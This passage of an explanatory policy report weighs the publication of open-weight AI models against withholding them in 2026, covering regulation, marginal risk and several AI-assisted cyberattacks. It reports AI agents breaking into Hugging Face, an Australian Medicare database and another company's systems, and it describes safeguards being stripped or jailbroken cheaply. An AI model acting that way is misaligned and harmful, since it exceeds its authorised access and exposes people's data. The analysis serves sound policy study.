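Officials have some reason for secrecy. A developer that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to do badly on them, and a published list of dangerous skills might help attackers. These risks would justify keeping the test questions secret, but not the definition of a covered model or the names of the trusted partners. The secrecy makes it hard to know who is responsible for a delay. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a government review played a part in Google's 13-day delay of Gemini 4 Carbon.

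Some American states have their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but doesn't require the state's approval before a release.

### American, European and Chinese rules for open-weight models

The federal review apparently excludes all open-weight models. Chinese models that compete with the American frontier, the ones that worry Washington most, can therefore enter the United States without review. MacCarthy thinks lobbying by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies partly explains the exclusion, and argues that publishing a model's weights is no reason to skip safety tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got into another company's systems during a test, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting its successor just because Meta planned to publish the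 new model's weights.

The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay, but it may not help all of them. Some smaller companies told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

Federal policy has favoured open-weight models for several years. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, partly so that American ones would become the standard abroad, but left the choice to developers. Two weeks later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the administration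 opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

The success of Chinese models has since complicated this policy. In 2026 some officials discussed restricting them in retaliation for alleged distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to the legal publication Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Politicians have also proposed milder measures, including a bill to promote American open models and a plan to make firms disclose their use of Chinese ones. Under the disclosure plan, companies could still use Kimi or Qwen, but a bank or hospital might stop if it had to tell its customers.

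The European Union generally treats open-source models more leniently than closed ones. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give regulators technical documents about their models and give other companies the information they need to build on them. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to do either, but it must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

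The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's R1 is below that threshold if Epoch AI's estimate of 4×10²⁴ is right. Many of the strongest models of 2026 are probably above it, and their developers must assess risks, test for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents whether or not they publish the weights.

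The licence matters too, because guidance from the European Commission excludes licences that forbid commercial use or set special terms for large users. Kimi K3's licence would probably be excluded because Moonshot requires a separate agreement with some large companies. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai published under the MIT licence, could qualify if its training compute was low enough.

In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine developers or order them to withdraw a model from the European market.

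China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't directly stop a Chinese company from publishing model weights for foreigners to download.

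President Xi Jinping supported open models in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this pairing of development and security to a speech Xi gave in 2014, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two for open-weight models. The House committees reported in November that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which fits that view.

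| | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary review, with the threat of an export order behind it | Apparently outside the review |
| European Union | Duties on documents, copyright and training data, and more for models with systemic risk | Fewer duties if the licence is fully open and the model doesn't have systemic risk |
| China | Security assessment and registration before a public service opens | Officially encouraged, with possible limits on the best models |

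### Did the ban push users towards Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the June order not to rely on American AI. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model anyone could use across borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its new model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

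These examples show that companies saw a chance to win customers, but not that any customers switched. Z.ai must have been building GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order can have affected only the model's timing and advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have built national models on Qwen, but both countries had already chosen it in 2025.

The usage data don't show a clear effect either. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, but most of that rise came before the order. Fortune (2026) reported on 16 June that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones there, and that four Chinese companies had made the previous week's four most-used models. By mid-July Chinese models held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits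 in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Z.ai, the newcomer among the companies, had just released a strong model, so its rise is weak evidence of the ban's effect.

Price explains the longer trend better. Most office work doesn't need the strongest model, as Axios points out, and Chinese models are cheap. People who lost access to Fable 5 in June also didn't have to switch to an open-weight model, because Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available.

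A ban could still have a slower effect. The House committees estimate that replacing a model can take months. Few companies would therefore have finished switching before Fable 5 came back. A foreign bank or ministry that decided in June to keep a downloaded model in reserve might not use it until the next ban, so the decision wouldn't show up in token counts before then.

The argument applies more strongly to bans on open-weight models. Just Security argues that universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to build their own models would turn to Chinese ones if Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights. Users who need to run a model on their own computers can't switch to a hosted American service, and five of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The June order didn't change those users' choices, because neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 had been available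 to download.

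## Is it safer to publish powerful models or to withhold them?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, so a developer has to judge the benefits and dangers before publishing them. The evidence from 2026 supports publishing most models. But it supports waiting some months to publish a model that is much better at hacking than anything people can already download, provided defenders can use the model in the meantime.

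### The case for publishing

People who favour open release usually argue from these premises:

1. Outsiders can study a published model and repair its faults.
2. People who run a model themselves keep their data private, and nobody can cut them off.
3. Defenders get the model as well as attackers.
4. More people share power over AI.

Even if all of these are true, publishing is only safer if the benefits outweigh the harm from misuse, which the premises don't address.

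Researchers need the weights for some safety work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that companies regularly retire closed models, so nobody can repeat experiments on them. Built-in filters also rule out some research, such as simulating how a group behaves when some members are abusive. AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research. But researchers also need the training data to trace a bias to its source or check whether a model was trained on the test questions, and most open-weight developers keep that data private.

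Repairing a published model is harder than studying it. A researcher who finds a fault can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep using it. Kapoor and colleagues add that open-weight developers generally don't see the usage records and feedback that closed developers use to improve their models.

The claim about privacy and control holds for organisations with their own hardware. A bank that ran its own copy of a model would not have been affected when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 19 days in June. A bank that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company still sends its data to another company, although it can usually switch to a different host.

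Hugging Face gave the best-known example of defenders using an open-weight model. OpenAI's agents broke into the site in July, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, keeps its best models closed. The incident shows that defenders can use open models, but not how much GLM-5.2 helped or whether a closed model would have done as well.

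Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hugging Face also employs many AI engineers, so its experience is a poor guide to what a hospital could do with the same model file.

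The argument about power is partly about who decides what a model will refuse to do. The developer of a closed model decides this alone, while anyone with a model's weights can change it. Kapoor and colleagues also worry that if most software depends on one model, a single flaw in it could cause widespread failures. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk because so many used the same companies' chips.

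Publishing models reduces that danger less than one might hope. It gives many people control over how they use a model, but a few companies still decide how to train most of the originals, and adapted versions tend to keep much of the original's behaviour. The Manhattan Institute notes that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, and a company that adapts one could inherit the problem without noticing.

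### The case for withholding

The opposite argument also has four premises, though its supporters often leave the last one unstated:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Attackers put a new model to use faster than defenders do.
4. Withholding a model keeps its abilities away from attackers.

No one seriously disputes that published weights cannot be recalled. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

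Open models often have few safeguards to remove. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, but the testers easily got past its refusals. A security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that by June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's limits.

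Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, a research group, found hundreds of methods that reliably defeated the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can still repair the safeguards and ban abusers, as long as they notice the abuse.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees that attackers currently have the advantage (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He thinks that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences will struggle to keep up for now. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a hospital can't let an agent experiment on the systems that keep patients alive.

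The argument for withholding a model is weakest where it assumes that this keeps the model's abilities from attackers, because other developers may publish something similar within months. Lawfare cites an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, which found it competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released one to two months earlier, but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Withholding a model may therefore delay the spread of the most dangerous skills for longer than that of routine ones.

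Attackers also use closed models. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* describes a Chinese state-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude for 80 to 90% of the work in each operation, while people stepped in at four to six decisions per break-in. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used AI to plan attacks, and most of the models they used were closed, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Criminals who can't bypass a model's safeguards themselves can buy jailbroken models and AI hacking services on underground markets, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

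### How much harm does one more release add?

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging a release by its marginal risk, the extra harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a search engine finds the same explanation in seconds.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from early 2024, surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies hadn't measured marginal risk, which is the risk open models add beyond what people can already do without them. Many had shown that a model could produce something harmful without checking whether a person could get it another way. The paper rated the marginal risk as low in some areas, including the automatic detection of software flaws. That rating applied to models like Llama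 2, which couldn't carry out an attack alone, and the paper predicted that the risk would change as models improved.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of a test that can be applied to the release of GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. In that experiment, the model turned published security fixes into attacks before users received the updates.

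*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The victim only had to open a web page, and the attacker could then read files on the computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

| Step of the test | Applied to GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
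|---|---|
| Specify the threat | A criminal with some money but little skill attacks people before their browser updates |
| Existing risk | Experts could already do this slowly by hand, and a few restricted closed models could do it quickly |
| Existing defences | The browser's built-in protections and frequent updates |
| Evidence of added risk | Six successes out of six, at about $1,000 each |
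| Difficulty of defending | Moderate for a browser maker, which can release fixes faster, but greater for organisations that update slowly |
| Uncertainty | High set-up costs, skilled researchers and no success against Chrome |

The release therefore added some risk, because a kind of attack that had needed an expert or special access became available to more people. But the attack was harder than the $1,000 figure suggests. Epoch's team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and failed attempts, which comes to over $16,000 per version. It spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome without success. A criminal would also have to find victims and avoid arrest.

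The experiment is also weaker evidence against open weights than it first appears. Ament and colleagues reached GLM-5.3 through companies that host it, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked them. Apart from describing the work as a security exercise, they behaved as attackers would. A closed model with safeguards this weak would have been just as useful to them. Open weights made a difference mainly because the researchers could have switched to another host if Z.ai had improved its own filters.

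The added risk also depends on when an equally capable model would have appeared anyway. Ament and colleagues expected Moonshot AI to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which seemed like it might be better at this kind of work, in early November. If Moonshot did, the release of GLM-5.3 brought the danger forward by about ten weeks.

The marginal-risk test has a weakness. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each release adds little risk, but many such releases can still take attackers from writing better spam to breaking into browsers. Marginal risk is a sensible guide for a company deciding whether to release one model, but a government judging whether open release in general is safe has to compare the present with a world in which none of those models came out.

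### Openness and the attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. It attributed the falling cost of such attacks to free hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks are programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a series of actions against a target. Security professionals built them to test their clients' defences.

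The NCSC named two sources of supply, open-weight models and resellers of illicit access to closed models, but didn't estimate how much each contributed. Without open models, some attackers would buy from a reseller. They would probably pay more and risk losing access whenever the developer found the account. The frameworks are a separate cause, and withholding a model's weights doesn't affect them.

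The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster and more cheaply. An assessment of marginal risk limited to new abilities would therefore have missed the whole rise.

The most prominent cases were in South Korea, where hackers breached at least seven financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The breaches were the first known case of AI agents hacking financial companies. President Lee Jae Myung said hacking had become easy even for people without specialised skills.

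The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security firm CrowdStrike. The attacker used Artex, a free Chinese framework, and relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, but also made some use of GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The attacker ran GLM and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program. Files from the investigation also show questions to "Claude" about where to sell stolen Korean data, but it isn't certain that Anthropic's own model answered them, because Claude Code can evidently work with other companies' models.

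The House committees present the South Korean case as an early warning about Chinese open-weight models. The case supports them in part, since the attacker mostly used one. But that model came from DeepSeek's cheap Flash line, and other models were better at hacking. The attacker seems to have needed a cheap model that wouldn't refuse its requests, which a closed service with weak safeguards could also provide. CrowdStrike hasn't established who the attacker was or how much data was stolen, and the published findings don't show whether the attacker downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid a company to run it.

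A campaign at the end of August affected far more organisations. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents, again running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a program that manages printers. The agents used flaws that had become public four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

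Open models therefore helped attackers in 2026, mostly because they were cheap and hard to monitor. Neither the Korean attacker nor the one in August needed the strongest model. Keeping the next frontier model private would have done little to prevent these attacks, because the attackers used models that were already public, and the capabilities of older frontier models had already spread.

A developer that withholds a model still has to control it, because closed models have done damage without any criminal involved. Australian officials said in September that OpenAI's agents had hacked a Medicare database that holds personal data on most Australians, according to Smalley, and OpenAI later apologised to the country's parliament.

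### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

If attackers will get most abilities eventually, withholding a model can only gain time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases an argument on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards.

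Toner agrees that AI could soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that one such attack could be catastrophic. But the best model in the world gets more expensive to train each year, while any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. A government can watch the handful of companies that build the largest models, but to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level, such as the ability to help a beginner build a weapon, it has to watch a growing number of people with ever smaller computers.

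Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical material that inspectors can look for. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limits on the spread of AI become less practical as more developers appear, and also block useful work.

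Toner therefore proposes treating the delay before an ability spreads as an adaptation buffer, a period in which society can prepare for it:

buffer = date the ability becomes widely available − date on which people can clearly foresee it

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. The buffer can begin before any model has the ability. For example, OpenAI warned that its Deep Research system was close to giving beginners real help with known biological threats, and Toner took this as the moment to start preparing. Preparation might include training the staff of power and water companies, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and planning for recovery after an attack.

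Toner doesn't promise that this will work, because several new dangers could arrive within a couple of years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Some people reply that society needs no special preparation because defenders will always have better models than attackers. Toner thinks better models may help in some cases, but only if people have already built them into their defences. The argument also covers only misuse by people, not the danger of losing control of an AI system.

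### Do defenders use the time?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase both to better models and to the company's improved methods of directing them.

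Even so, GLM-5.3 could break into every version of Firefox that Epoch AI tested that autumn. Finding and fixing more flaws doesn't fully protect users if attackers can learn from the fixes before users get the updates, and it may even give attackers more to work with for a time. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second flaw that wasn't yet public, which Epoch reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which gives attackers less time, but Epoch's attacks took less than two days to build.

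Software makers generally seem to have used the time well. Martin reported in September that they had issued fixes at record rates over the summer, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Many of the organisations that run the software did less. The NCSC said that good security practice, which was advised long before Mythos Preview, would have prevented nearly everything it had seen that autumn.

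*Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that Korean banks increased their security budgets, hired specialists and began testing their systems with AI after the breaches. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3%, in the 11 days from 30 September. The decline gave the banks a strong financial reason to act, but it came six months after the warning about AI hacking.

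A longer delay would therefore help software makers more than banks or schools, unless someone also pushes them to act. It would matter more in biology, where defenders can't release a fix overnight. Testing a vaccine or building a system to detect outbreaks takes far longer than four to seven months, which is how far AISI found open models trail in hacking.

### Middle courses

Developers have options between publishing a model immediately and keeping it closed for good. AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety, but that developers could reduce the risk by combining changes to training, safeguards, outside checks and access.

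Delaying the release is the simplest option. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it let selected security partners use the model in controlled conditions, Axios reported. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's policy of making organisations register for their best hacking models. Two weeks gave the partners time to find some flaws, but was much too short for most other organisations to install the fixes. The model's safeguards were also still weak after the delay, and Anthropic's researchers later got past them with simple tricks. However, Z.ai showed that a company can delay a release and still keep its promise to publish.

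American labs want Congress to exempt them from some competition laws so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that, in return, they be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent experts have assessed the risks. Users could then plan ahead, and a developer couldn't use safety as an excuse to withhold everything. Much would depend on who assessed the risks and how much risk they would accept, and the labs might decide that the exemption wasn't worth the obligation to publish.

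A developer could filter hazardous material, such as detailed information on dangerous viruses, out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the knowledge in the model, so a short round of fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If the model never learned the material, an attacker would have to find it and train the model on it.

Filtering training data should work better for specialised biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at writing and repairing software has already learned most of what it needs to attack software. Even in biology, filtering may not be enough, because distillation can pass on dangerous abilities indirectly, as Anthropic found. An attacker could also give the model the missing documents to read. Filtering could also hinder legitimate research, since a vaccine researcher may need the same knowledge.

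Developers can also give vetted researchers more access than the public gets. Handing over the weights risks a leak like LLaMA's, but developers could instead let researchers examine the weights on the company's computers. This would allow much of the safety research that now depends on open models, but the company would still choose the researchers and could end the arrangement if it disliked their findings.

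Security teams mostly need to use a model rather than study its weights, so a hosted version with fewer restrictions is enough. Project Glasswing gave hundreds of organisations this kind of access, and Mozilla's results show how much one organisation could do with it. Half the victims of the August campaign were schools. They would have gained little from joining such a programme, because few schools have anyone who could use a hacking model or protect a print server within four days of learning of a flaw.
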